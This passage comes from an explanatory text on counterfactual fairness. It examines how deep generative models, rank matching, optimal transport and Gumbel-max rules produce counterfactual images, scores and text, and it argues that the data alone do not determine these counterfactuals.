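A simulation in which the method is given only the data is a harder test, but its result still depends on the equations the researcher wrote. Two simulators of the invented test, one with ρ = 1 and the other with ρ = −1, produce identically distributed data, so any method that learns only from the data will behave the same way on both. A method that returns X − 10A has an average true gap of zero in the first simulation and 16 points in the second. Real test scores with the same two bell curves would fit either simulator.

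## Counterfactual images and text from deep generative models

A causal model can represent a test score with one equation, but a face classifier takes thousands of pixels as input, and nobody can write by hand how a person's skin colour or sex affects each of them. Researchers who audit software that processes photographs, medical scans or letters therefore train neural networks to act as the model's equations.

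### Learning the equation for an image

Most of this work follows the framework in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020). The framework assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, and trains a separate network for each variable to produce it from its direct causes and its own background variable. Together, the networks form a deep structural causal model. Counterfactuals require abduction, which infers background values from an image, in addition to generating realistic images. The framework allows three kinds of network, which infer these values in different ways.

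A normalising flow uses only reversible steps to turn a draw from a simple distribution, such as the normal, into a data value, so running it backwards recovers the draw exactly. On the invented test, a flow would learn 50 + 10U for one group and 60 + 10U for the other, and would give the person who scored 65 a counterfactual score of 75. This answer comes from the flow's design, because flows for single numbers normally use a function that always rises with the background variable, which leaves only one way to pair the two groups.

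Flows are expensive for images, so Pawlowski and colleagues use an autoencoder there. It splits the background variable into a short code z, which captures the broad content of the picture, and a leftover for each pixel. From the code and the attributes, a decoder network predicts an average value μ for every pixel, and the leftover is the difference between that average and the real picture. An encoder network infers a distribution for z from the image. If the leftovers have a constant spread, the counterfactual image is

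x̃ = x + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a),

which is the original picture plus the change in the decoder's output when the attribute changes. Fine detail survives because it sits in x.

The third kind is adversarial. It trains an encoder and a generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real images paired with their inferred background values from generated images paired with the values that produced them. Pawlowski and colleagues described this option but did not test it.

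The autoencoder's formula resembles the shift model, and matches it when the code carries no information. The decoder averages are then 50 and 60, and 65 becomes 75. When the code does carry information, training does not determine the counterfactual. One decoder could learn 50 + 10z for A = 0 and 60 + 10z for A = 1. Another could learn the same function for A = 0 but 60 − 10z for A = 1, with an encoder that flips the sign of z for that group. Both reach the same value of the training objective, because z and −z are equally likely under a standard normal. For the person who scored 65, z is about 1.5, so the first decoder gives 65 + 75 − 65 = 75 and the second gives 65 + 45 − 65 = 45. An image code often has hundreds of dimensions, and the rotations that Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman describe can mix any of them.

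Pawlowski and colleagues measured the true error of their method on simulated data. They altered images of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes make a digit brighter, and trained three models with different graphs. They used each model to predict how the digits would look with strokes two units thicker, and compared the predictions with the correct images.

| Assumed graph | Error in rebuilding the original | Error in the counterfactual |
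|---|---|---|
| Thickness and brightness do not affect the image | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Both affect the image, but thickness does not affect brightness | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| The true graph | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The second model rebuilt images slightly better than the third and fitted the data better overall, with a bound on the log-likelihood of −5,526.5 against −5,692.9 (higher is better). But its counterfactual error was almost twice as large, because it thickened the strokes without brightening them. On real images, a researcher could have checked only the measures on which the wrong model did better.

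Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Raising a person's age in the model enlarged the fluid-filled ventricles and shrank the brain slightly, while the folds of the cortex stayed recognisably the same. They suggest that a second scan of the same person a few years later could serve as an approximate counterfactual for age, but no such scan is possible for race.

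### Testing a face classifier

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) use such images to test a classifier for fairness. They built an adversarial generator and trained it on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 labels such as "Smiling", "Pale Skin" and "Attractive". The classifier they tested predicts the label "Attractive".

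In their graph for the main test, each attribute affects the image and no attribute affects another. They left out the label "Male" because they thought social perceptions of gender were too inconsistent to support an unbiased graph. To generate a counterfactual face, the encoder infers a code from the photograph and its labels, and the generator rebuilds the face from that code with one or two labels changed.

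Dash and colleagues sampled 10,000 test photographs and generated up to seven counterfactuals for each, skipping any photograph that already had the attribute in question. The generator does not reproduce a photograph perfectly even when no label changes. They therefore compared each counterfactual with the rebuilt version of the photograph, so that errors in rebuilding would not count as bias. Their score is

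bias = P(label changes from "not attractive" to "attractive") − P(label changes the other way),

and they treat anything beyond 0.05 in either direction as significant. They also tried two ordinary image edits for comparison, a mirror flip and added brightness.

| Change to the image | Predictions that changed | Share of those that became "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
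| Brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

Hair colour alone never crosses the threshold, and adding pale skin raises the score by 0.09 to 0.14. The text contradicts the table in one place. Dash and colleagues say that the changes for blond hair and pale skin went mostly from attractive to not attractive, which would make the bias negative, but the table's figures give a positive bias of 0.155 × (0.738 − 0.262), or about 0.07.

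The evidence of a preference for pale skin looks fairly good across the whole test set. However, a generator may learn everything that distinguishes celebrity photographs labelled "Pale Skin" from the rest, which might include flash, make-up or studio lighting. The brightness row reduces this concern a little, since uniform brightening favoured neither label.

In the same row, brightening changed 19.2% of the predictions, but the bias score was almost zero because the changes went equally in both directions. If a change of skin colour had the same pattern, nearly a fifth of people would get a different verdict and the classifier would still score as fair. Dash and colleagues offer a proof that zero bias implies counterfactual fairness, but they treat an average over the test images as a probability for one image. Kusner and colleagues had objected to average effects for this reason.

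A second test changed the label "Young", which in the assumed graph affects grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses. Making people older gave a bias of −0.136, and making them younger gave 0.087. Both figures include any effect of age that passes through glasses, so anyone who thinks it is acceptable for a classifier to respond to glasses would want a different counterfactual.

Dash and colleagues showed people ten pairs of images, each a reconstructed face and its counterfactual, and asked which of the two had been edited. The 66 responses averaged 5.15 correct out of ten, about what guessing would give, so the counterfactual faces look as natural as the reconstructed ones. The test does not measure whether they are the faces the people pictured would have had.

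They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the difference between its outputs for the two images. The bias fell from 0.159 to 0.032 for black hair and pale skin and from 0.154 to 0.012 for brown hair and pale skin, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. They measured the improvement on faces from the same generator they used for the penalty, so the result is circular in the same way as those of the law school and Adult studies.

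Dash and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments cannot determine counterfactuals, so they assume that the true model belongs to a family in which the data determine the equations. They call the work an early prototype that is "not suitable for deployment".

### Three checks without a true counterfactual

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, proposed testing generators against three properties that counterfactuals have in every structural causal model.

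- Composition: setting an attribute to the value it already has returns the original image.
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and then changing it back returns the original image.
- Effectiveness: after the change, the image shows the new value of the attribute.

Testing composition and reversibility requires only a measure of distance between images. To test effectiveness, researchers usually train a second classifier to predict the attribute from the generated image.

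These checks catch real faults. Monteiro and colleagues tried them on coloured handwritten digits, where one task was to change the digit. A "generator" that returned every image unchanged had perfect composition and reversibility, but a classifier found the requested digit only 10.5% of the time, about chance for ten digits. An autoencoder that ignored the original image produced the requested digit 97% of the time, but its composition error was 19.0. With its encoder switched on, the same autoencoder had a composition error of 6.0 after one empty edit and 17.4 after ten in a row, by which point the image was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one.

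The checks also trade off against each other on photographs of faces. When the generator inferred all 42 layers of its code from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the score for adding or removing a smile was 0.85 out of 1. Inferring only eight layers raised the smile score to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9.

With the invented test, we can apply the same checks to rules whose disagreements are known. Suppose the researcher converts everyone with A = 0 to A = 1 and measures effectiveness with a classifier that guesses the group from the score alone. The best such classifier guesses A = 1 for any score above 55 and is right for about 69% of real members of that group.

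| Rule | Counterfactual for 65 | After an empty edit | After changing A and changing it back | Generated scores that read as A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | 65 | 65 | 65 | 31% |
| Shift model (ρ = 1) | 75 | 65 | 65 | 69% |
| Mirror model (ρ = −1) | 45 | 65 | 65 | 69% |
| Unrelated scores (ρ = 0) | Random, around 60 | 65 | Random, around 50 | 69% |

The mirror model subtracts the score from 110 in both directions, so 65 becomes 45 and then 65 again. It passes all three checks exactly as well as the shift model, although their counterfactual scores for this person differ by 30 points.

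A generator that passes these checks behaves like some structural causal model. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), which uses the same checks, describes the three properties as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. The theorems behind this description show that the properties hold in every causal model and that they imply whatever else holds in every causal model. Satisfying them therefore does not show which causal model is the true one. Monteiro and colleagues themselves say that the true model remains unidentified.

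The last row of the table shows that the correct generator fails the reversibility check if ρ is 0. Converting a person to the other group and back gives an unrelated score each time, which misses the original by 11.3 points on average. Even at ρ = 0.9, the correct generator would miss by 4.9 points. Monteiro and colleagues restrict the reversibility measure to invertible equations, in which the record determines the background variable exactly. They acknowledge that researchers can seldom tell whether a real equation is invertible, and they assumed invertibility for their experiments. A researcher who picks the generator with the best reversibility is therefore choosing ρ = 1 or ρ = −1 in advance.

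### Edits that change other traits

Diffusion models, the networks behind most current image generators, further complicate effectiveness. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Running the steps backwards from a real photograph estimates the noise that would have produced it, and this estimate serves as the background variable. The model then removes the noise again with a changed attribute.

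The change often comes out too faint, so researchers strengthen it with a technique called classifier-free guidance. If c stands for the full list of attributes and ω for the strength of the guidance, the model samples from a distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(c | x)^ω.

The term p(c | x) is the probability of those attributes given the image, and raising it to a power favours images that show the attributes clearly. Since c contains every attribute, guidance also strengthens the ones that the edit was not meant to change. Suppose an auditor edits a disease in a woman's scan, and two candidate images are equal except that one looks female with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. Without extra guidance (ω = 1), the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second. With ω = 3, it is 3.4 times as likely, so the edited scan tends to look more female than the original.

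Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this attribute amplification. On MIMIC, a collection of hospital data that includes chest X-rays, changing the medical finding in an image also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. Earlier work had traced a similar fault to fine-tuning a generator with a classifier, but Xia and colleagues find that guidance causes it even when the causal graph is right. Their remedy splits the attributes into groups and gives each group its own strength:

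p(x) · p(c₁ | x)^ω₁ · p(c₂ | x)^ω₂ · …

Attributes that the intervention affects get a high ω, and the others keep a normal one. The formula assumes that the groups are independent of each other given the image, and the user must supply the causal graph that sorts attributes into these groups. Xia and colleagues report fewer unwanted changes and better reversibility on faces and medical images, without retraining the diffusion model.

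Amplification can produce a spurious gap in a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor tests a diagnostic classifier by changing the patient's sex in an image that shows pneumonia. If guidance also makes the pneumonia more visible, the classifier becomes more confident, and the auditor will attribute the difference to sex. An effectiveness check on sex alone would not reveal this, and stronger guidance would probably improve the result of that check.

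*Causal-Adapter* (2026) contains some of the most recent measurements. The method adds a small trainable network to an existing text-to-image diffusion model and learns an equation for each attribute, which adds normally distributed noise to an average that depends on the attribute's causes. One experiment compared it with three commercial image editors given text instructions. The task below was to change whether a person has a beard. The researchers used classifiers to detect the beard and the person's sex, which the edit should not affect.

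| Editor | Beard reads as intended | Sex reads as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Adapter | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 92% | 36% |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 88% | 44% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 86% | 50% |

With every editor, the classifier assigned the wrong sex to at least half of the edited faces. The editors may have made the whole face more masculine when they added a beard. Or the classifier may have learned to treat a beard as proof that someone is a man, since celebrity photographs contain almost no bearded women. Monteiro and colleagues warn about such shortcuts. In their digit experiment, colour and digit were correlated in the training data, and the digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to break the correlation raised it to 96.7%.

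Effectiveness also does not reliably identify the correct causal graph. *Causal-Adapter* includes a test on brain scans with the correct graph, a wrong graph and no graph. The error in ventricle size after an edit was between 0.028 and 0.032 in every case. The error in brain volume was lower with the correct graph after an edit to brain volume itself (0.090 against 0.145 with the wrong graph), but lower with the wrong graph after an edit to the patient's sex (0.030 against 0.110).

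Reversibility improved far more. After Causal-Adapter added or removed glasses and then undid the edit, the result differed from the original photograph by 0.049, compared with 0.185 for an earlier diffusion method. The researchers present this as an empirical look at identifiability but caution that "strong empirical recovery does not imply a formal identifiability guarantee". The caveat is warranted, because the mirror model recovers every original score exactly.

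De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) write in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* that recent deep counterfactual methods "lack an identification strategy and cannot support causal claims". The methods they criticize include the 2020 framework, which Glocker co-wrote. They also prove that one type of flow gives a unique counterfactual image under stated assumptions.

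### Rewriting text with the same randomness

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It therefore has the form of a structural equation, in which the direct causes are the prompt and the text so far, and the background variable is the randomness of the draw. If the model has written a letter about someone, an auditor can infer the randomness behind that letter, change the person's sex in the prompt, and run the model again with the same randomness to see what it would have written. Swapping the name in a prompt and comparing many letters for each version instead measures a difference between groups of letters, without pairing individual letters.

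The auditor needs a rule for how randomness turns probabilities into a word. A common choice is the Gumbel–max rule, which Pawlowski and colleagues also suggest for discrete variables. For each word k, the rule draws a number V between 0 and 1, computes the noise term g = −ln(−ln V), and picks the word with the largest value of

ln p(k) + g(k).

This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. For abduction, the auditor draws noise terms at random for each position in the letter, keeping only those under which the model would choose the word that was actually written. The auditor then changes the prompt, and the model chooses a word at each position using the new probabilities and the old noise.

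Suppose a model writing a reference letter has two candidates for the next word. For a woman, it writes "diligent" with probability 0.6 and "brilliant" with probability 0.4. For a man, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The table compares the Gumbel–max rule with two alternatives that match its probabilities for each prompt. One uses fresh randomness for the second letter. The other draws a single number V uniformly between 0 and 1 for both letters, and writes "brilliant" for a woman if V is above 0.6 and for a man if V is below 0.7.

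| Rule | A woman's "diligent" would have been "brilliant" | A woman's "brilliant" would have stayed | Letters whose word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel–max, same noise | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Fresh randomness | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| Single V, opposite ends | 100% | 25% | 90% |

An audit could therefore report that sex changes 30%, 54% or 90% of the letters. The Gumbel–max rule gives the lowest figure that these probabilities allow, because it never switches to a word unless that word has gained probability relative to the one originally written. That seems a reasonable idea of "the same letter for a man", but it is an assumption about randomness that no number of letters could test. The composition and reversibility checks do not help either, because both rules that keep their noise return the original letter when the prompt is repeated, or changed and then changed back.

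The auditor of a language model is otherwise better placed than the auditor of a law school. Anyone can run the model on both prompts as often as they like, so selection and hidden common causes are not a problem, and only the pairing of outputs remains open. The auditor can even look up the actual rule in the software. Many programs draw one random number V and go down the vocabulary list, adding up probabilities until the total passes V. This rule determines what the model would have written, but with three or more words the answer depends on the order of the list. An auditor would struggle to explain to an applicant why that order should affect whether the letter was fair.

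Counterfactuals for text written by a person, such as a job application, need stronger assumptions. The language model serves as a model of the applicant, and the noise table has to represent everything about the applicant that the model did not predict. This makes sense only if the model's probabilities describe how people in each group write, and if the Gumbel–max rule pairs people across the groups correctly. Changing a word early in the text also changes the probabilities of all the words after it, so the counterfactual application may list different jobs or a different degree.

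## Assumptions that pick out a single counterfactual

An auditor who wants to report one counterfactual score needs an assumption strong enough to exclude every other score that fits the data. Several papers each state such an assumption exactly and prove that only one counterfactual satisfies it.

### Keeping everyone's rank

The best-known assumption concerns a single numerical feature. Suppose that one background variable U produces the score X, that X always increases with U in both groups, and that A and X share no hidden common cause. Then everyone keeps their rank. The person with A = 0 who scored 65 did better than 93% of that group. With A = 1, the same person would have done better than 93% of the other group, which takes a score of 75. In symbols,

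X(1) = F₁⁻¹(F₀(X)),

where F₀(x) is the share of the group with A = 0 that scores x or less, and F₁⁻¹ turns a share back into a score in the other group.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove this for features whose distribution has no gaps or ties. They credit the theorem to Lu and colleagues, who published it in 2020 in work on reinforcement learning. Because a higher U always means a higher score, a person's rank on the test equals their rank on U. Since there is no hidden common cause, U has the same distribution in both groups, so a given U has the same rank in each. Researchers can measure U on any scale without changing the result.

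The score may also fall with U, as long as it falls in both groups. In an example from De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The equations X = A + U and X = A + 1 − U produce the same data, and both give a counterfactual of 1.8 for a person with A = 0 and X = 0.8. An equation that rises with U in one group and falls in the other, like the mirror model, fits the data equally well but gives 1.2.

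Additive noise, where X equals a group constant plus U, is a special case of rank matching that is easier to refute because it requires the two groups to have the same spread. If scores in the group with A = 1 had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the data would rule out additive noise, while rank matching would turn 65 into 67.5. The two groups' scores alone can never rule out rank matching, since a rule that preserves rank can turn any continuous distribution into any other. Only further measurements can rule it out, such as a trait that predicts scores in one group but not in the other.

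Rank preservation means that any two people would rank in the same order whether both belonged to one group or both belonged to the other. This may fail for pay. Suppose a man earns 60 + 10T thousand dollars a year, where T is skill and follows a standard normal distribution. A woman without children earns the same as a man with her skill, but the employer pays mothers $15,000 less. Half the women are mothers, motherhood is unrelated to skill, and the payroll does not record who has children.

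| Employee | Skill | Actual pay | True pay as a man | Pay as a man by rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 | 55 | 70 | 61.9 |
| Woman without children | 0 | 60 | 60 | 65.7 |

Rank matching keeps the woman without children ahead of the mother. It puts the mother's loss at 6.9 when she lost 15, and the other woman's at 5.7 when she lost nothing. The payroll would not reveal the mistake, because the matched salaries of all the women reproduce the men's salaries exactly.

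De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues say such models benefit fairness because they prevent people from swapping ranks. This is a benefit only if the real process does not swap ranks either. The researchers say that whether the condition is appropriate depends on the context.

### Two features and a rotation

Ranks work because numbers have only one order. With two features there is no such order, and the theorem fails.

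Suppose everyone takes a maths test and a reading test. The mean score on each test is 50 in the group with A = 0 and 60 in the group with A = 1. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated. Two independent standard normal background variables, V and W, produce the scores. In the obvious model, V determines maths and W determines reading in both groups. A person with A = 0 who scored 65 in maths and 50 in reading has V = 1.5 and W = 0, and would have scored 75 in maths and 60 in reading with A = 1.

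We can apply Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's rotation by turning the pair (V, W) by 90 degrees for A = 1 only, so that maths becomes 60 − 10W and reading becomes 60 + 10V. The data stay the same, but the person who was good at maths would have scored 60 in maths and 75 in reading. A rotation of 45 degrees would give them 70.6 on both tests.

All these models are invertible, so assuming invertibility does not narrow them down. With a single normal background variable, the only continuous one-to-one change that preserves its distribution is to reverse its sign, and the assumption that scores rise with U excludes that. With two such variables, rotating them by any angle preserves their joint distribution. Researchers therefore need a stronger assumption to single out one model, and most proposals choose an order for the features or a penalty for changing them.

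### Choosing an order

The choice matters when the groups differ in more than their averages. Suppose maths and reading have a correlation of 0.6 in the group with A = 0 but are unrelated in the group with A = 1, where reading has a standard deviation of 15. All other figures stay the same.

Matching each test by its own rank would give the person 75 in maths and 60 in reading. This rule contradicts the data, because the records it generates would keep the correlation of 0.6, which the real group with A = 1 does not have.

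Plečko and Meinshausen instead preserve ranks along the causal graph, taking the features in causal order and ranking each person among people with the same values of the earlier features. If maths comes first, the maths score of 65 becomes 75. Among people with A = 0 who scored 65 in maths, reading averages 59 with a standard deviation of 8, so a reading score of 50 is at the 13th percentile. The 13th percentile of reading among people with A = 1 is 43.1. If reading comes first, the reading score of 50 becomes 60, and the maths score of 65 is at the 97th percentile among people with A = 0 who scored 50 in reading, which gives 78.8. Both orders reproduce the data for A = 1 exactly.

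A correct graph with an arrow from reading to maths puts reading first. The method then assumes that, among people with equal reading scores, group membership never changes who is better at maths. If neither skill affects the other but both reflect some unmeasured ability, the graph doesn't determine which comes first.

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, work out how much a researcher must know to answer every counterfactual question about a system. They call two causal models exogenously isomorphic if the models share a causal order and each background variable in one can be converted into its counterpart in the other without changing the output of any equation. The conversion must be one-to-one, turn the first variable's distribution into the second's, and not depend on any other variable. In the shift model, for example, a researcher could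 replace the normal variable U with its percentile. Reversing the sign of U only for people with A = 1, which turns the shift model into the mirror model, is not allowed because the conversion depends on A.

Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models give the same result for every counterfactual. Matching background values produce the same outcome in every hypothetical world, so the probabilities of those outcomes are also the same.

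Chen and Du then look for assumptions that make all the models that fit the data isomorphic. According to one theorem, it is enough that the equations are invertible, the causal order is known, and all the models share the rule that carries each variable's value under one set of causes to its value under another. But that rule is the coupling, so assuming it is shared comes close to assuming the answer. They acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify in practice.

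A more usable theorem concerns triangular monotonic models. In these, each feature depends on the features before it and on its own background variable, always rising or always falling with that variable. If the background variables are independent, all such models with the same feature order and data distribution are isomorphic. This is because combining the equations for two groups gives a rule that converts one group's records into the other's. The rule is triangular, meaning each converted feature depends only on its original value and those of earlier features, and each converted feature increases with its original value. Only one rule of that kind converts one group's distribution into the other's, and it is the sequential rank matching just described. Earlier theorems, including the one-dimensional rank theorem, are special cases.

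Chen and Du tested this on 50 simulated datasets with three to eight variables each. They trained networks under the full set of assumptions and then dropped one assumption at a time. The table gives the average error of the counterfactuals for two kinds of network, one built from a chain of triangular steps and one that moves points continuously.

| Assumptions kept | Chain of steps | Continuous movement |
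|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Order reversed | 2.64 | 0.79 |
| Background variables not independent | 1.69 | 0.53 |
| Not triangular | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Reversing the order clearly worsens the results with continuous movement. The larger figures for the chain are less reliable. The 95% interval around 2.64 is ±3.72, so a few datasets probably account for most of the error. Allowing dependent background variables barely changes the right-hand column. More importantly, all the simulated data came from triangular monotonic equations, so the experiment shows that the assumptions are useful when they are true.

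For a feature with many components, such as an image, the theorem also requires the components to be ordered, and it is hard to justify putting one pixel before another.

### Choosing a cost

Optimal transport does not require choosing an order. It began as the problem of moving a pile of sand into the shape of another with the least effort. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) treat the two groups' records as the piles and pair people across the groups so that the average squared distance between paired records is as small as possible. They build on a 2020 proposal by Black and colleagues to replace causal models with optimal transport.

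If nothing in the model causes A and there are no hidden common causes, the counterfactual records have the same distribution as the real members of the other group, so the causal model is needed only to pair individuals across groups. De Lara and colleagues therefore define a transport-based counterfactual model as any pairing that reproduces both groups and gives the same pairs in both directions.

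Optimal transport selects one such pairing. For a single feature it is rank matching. For several, a theorem by the mathematician Yann Brenier and later results guarantee, under mild conditions, that exactly one rule that is the gradient of a convex function converts one distribution into the other, and that this is the cheapest rule. For the maths and reading scores, m and r, it is approximately

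new maths = 60 + 1.21(m − 50) − 0.47(r − 50)
new reading = 60 − 0.47(m − 50) + 1.74(r − 50).

This gives the person 78.1 in maths and 52.9 in reading. A linear rule can be such a gradient only if its two cross-effects are equal, and here both are −0.47. Matching maths first gives cross-effects of 0 and −1.125, so a causal model that leads to that rule cannot agree with optimal transport.

De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport recovers the true counterfactuals when the true conversion rule is the gradient of a convex function. The theorem also requires that the record determines the background variables, that A has no causes and shares no hidden causes with the features, and that the features have a density with finite variance. Linear additive models meet the gradient condition because changing A only adds a constant to each feature. So do models in which changing A multiplies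 all the features by the same positive factor and adds a constant to each.

Their counterexample has the equations X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = AX₁² + U₂. Changing A from 0 to 1 leaves X₁ unchanged and adds X₁² to X₂, and this map is not a gradient. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, a gradient map that left X₁ unchanged could not produce the curved relation between X₁ and X₂ in the group with A = 1, because it would have to change X₂ without regard to X₁. Optimal transport must therefore change X₁ for some people, although A does not affect it. For example, if A were sex and X₁ were age, optimal transport would change some people's age when it changed their sex.

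Optimal transport gives sensible-looking results on real data. De Lara and colleagues applied it to the measurements of 260 women and 247 men to find a female counterpart for Bob, a man of 190 cm and 80 kg. The result was a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. Changing only his recorded sex would have produced a woman of 190 cm and 80 kg, which is rare. On the law school data, optimal transport paired Black and white students in much the same way as a linear causal model. The linear model gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, and optimal transport made poor matches for students with unusual records.

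As a claim about people, this pairing means that belonging to another group would have changed their features as little as possible in total. De Lara and colleagues relate this to the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a counterfactual describes the most similar alternative world. But similarity depends on the units. If the reading test reported every score multiplied by three, differences in reading would count nine times as much, and the same method would give 78.7 in maths and, converted back to the old scale, 58.8 in reading.

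De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use the same mathematics to train a flow that moves random noise to the data along continuous paths. They choose the flow with the lowest average squared speed. They assume no hidden common causes, as many background variables as features, and densities that stay between positive limits on bounded convex regions. Under these assumptions, exactly one such flow exists for each value of A, and it is invertible. To generate a counterfactual, the researcher runs the flow for the person's actual group backwards from their data to the noise, then runs the other group's flow forwards from that noise.

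This route through the noise need not match the optimal transport map from one group to the other. With standard normal noise, it gives the person 77.8 in maths and 51.1 in reading, whereas direct transport gives 78.1 and 52.9. The choice of noise distribution can also change the counterfactual when there are two features, though not when there is only one. Noise with a correlation of 0.6, for instance, would give the same scores as direct transport. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues fix a uniform distribution and treat the choice as essentially arbitrary, because an invertible map connects any two distributions.

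| Rule for a person with A = 0, maths 65 and reading 50 | Maths | Reading | Reading above 55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, maths first | 75.0 | 43.1 | No |
| Ranks, reading first | 78.8 | 60.0 | Yes |
| Optimal transport | 78.1 | 52.9 | No |
| Optimal transport, reading scores tripled | 78.7 | 58.8 | Yes |
| Least-energy flows from standard normal noise | 77.8 | 51.1 | No |

All five rules reproduce the data for A = 1 exactly. Suppose a college requires a reading score above 55 and rejects this person. Whether the rejection counts as unfair depends on the order of the tests or the units of the reading score.

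With several features, preserving rank also doesn't guarantee that someone who is ahead of another person on every feature stays ahead. If this person had scored 51 in reading, they would have been ahead, on both tests, of someone with A = 0 who scored 50 on each. Optimal transport would then give them 54.6 in reading with A = 1, but give the other person 60. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that people keep their order on every feature only under extra conditions.

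The main numerical test uses ellipses. Each record is one point on an ellipse, and the model must infer the rest of the ellipse from that point. The least-energy flow had an average error of 0.76%, against 607% for a flow from an earlier paper. The newer paper's own ordinary flow, which has no guarantee of uniqueness, had an error of 2.30%, so most of the improvement did not come from optimal transport. The test also suits the theory, because moving from one angle to another only multiplies each coordinate by a positive factor.

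### Jobs and other categories

Ranks cannot be used for a feature like occupation, whose values have no natural order. The usual choice is the Gumbel–max rule, which adds noise to each category's log probability and picks the category with the highest total. The same rule is used for a language model's words.

In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag gave a justification for this rule, a property they called counterfactual stability. Suppose a person is in category i, with probability pᵢ in their own group and pᵢ′ in the other. Stability requires that the person would not have been in category j if

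pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′ / pⱼ.

A person switches to another category only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than that of their current category. The Gumbel–max rule has this property because changing the group adds ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ) to the score of category i and ln(pⱼ′/pⱼ) to the score of category j. If i was ahead and gains at least as much as j, it stays ahead.

With two categories, stability leaves only one answer. With three it does not, as an invented labour market shows.

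| Job | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 25% |
| Nursing | 30% | 30% |
| Engineering | 20% | 45% |

Under the Gumbel–max rule, a woman who works as a nurse would have had a 20% chance of being an engineer if she had been a man. A second rule keeps every nurse in nursing and moves half the women in retail to engineering, so her chance is zero. A third rule orders the jobs as retail, nursing, engineering and matches women to men by rank, so half the women in retail become nurses and 83% of the nurses become engineers. All three rules reproduce the table and satisfy counterfactual stability, the principle that justifies the Gumbel–max rule. The 20% therefore also depends on the particular noise in that rule.

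Stability can be false. It implies that no female nurse would have worked in retail had she been a man, because retail's share is lower among men than among women while nursing's share is the same. If nursing colleges recruit mainly at girls' schools, some of these nurses might well have worked in retail had they been boys.

### What uniqueness proves

Each of these theorems shows that the data determine the counterfactual if the true model belongs to a certain class. The proofs are sound, but they give no reason to think that the true model belongs to that class. In the one-dimensional theorem, for example, if we assume instead that scores rise with U when A = 0 and fall with U when A = 1, the same proof, with the ranks reversed in one group, singles out the mirror model and its score of 45.

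De Lara and colleagues defend optimal transport on more modest grounds. They concede that no quantitative rule selects the pairing and that intuition and convenience guide the choice, but they point out that causal models are uncertain too. Their pairings always produce records like those of real people, whereas a wrong causal model can produce impossible ones. This is a fair argument for realistic records, but it does not help to choose between equally realistic pairings.

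A convention can also guarantee a group fairness criterion. De Lara and colleagues prove that a predictor that is fair under any transport-based pairing satisfies demographic parity, whether or not the pairing is causally correct. Plečko and Meinshausen show that, with data adapted by their method, some group criterion holds even if the counterfactual model is wrong. It may be demographic parity, equal error rates or equally reliable predictions, depending on the graph and on which influences of A the researcher accepts as legitimate. However, a researcher who only wants a group criterion can enforce it without generating counterfactuals.

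In a legal or administrative setting, a fixed rule such as "compare each applicant with the person of the same rank in the other group" has the advantage that everyone can understand it, recompute it and object to it. A report that uses the rule should describe the result as a comparison with a person of equal rank, not as what the applicant would have scored.

Organisations can also abuse the freedom to choose a convention. De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some transport-based pairing. A college could admit the top 16% of one group and the bottom 16% of the other, pair admitted applicants with admitted ones and rejected with rejected, and report that no decision depends on the group. They warn that organisations could use this to make unfair classifiers look fair, and they ask practitioners to justify their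 pairing unless legal experts impose one. Choosing the pairing rule before training the classifier would prevent this, but it would not make the rule correct. Under rank matching, for example, the mother who lost 15 thousand dollars would still be owed only 6.9 thousand.

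## Reporting a range over all the models that fit

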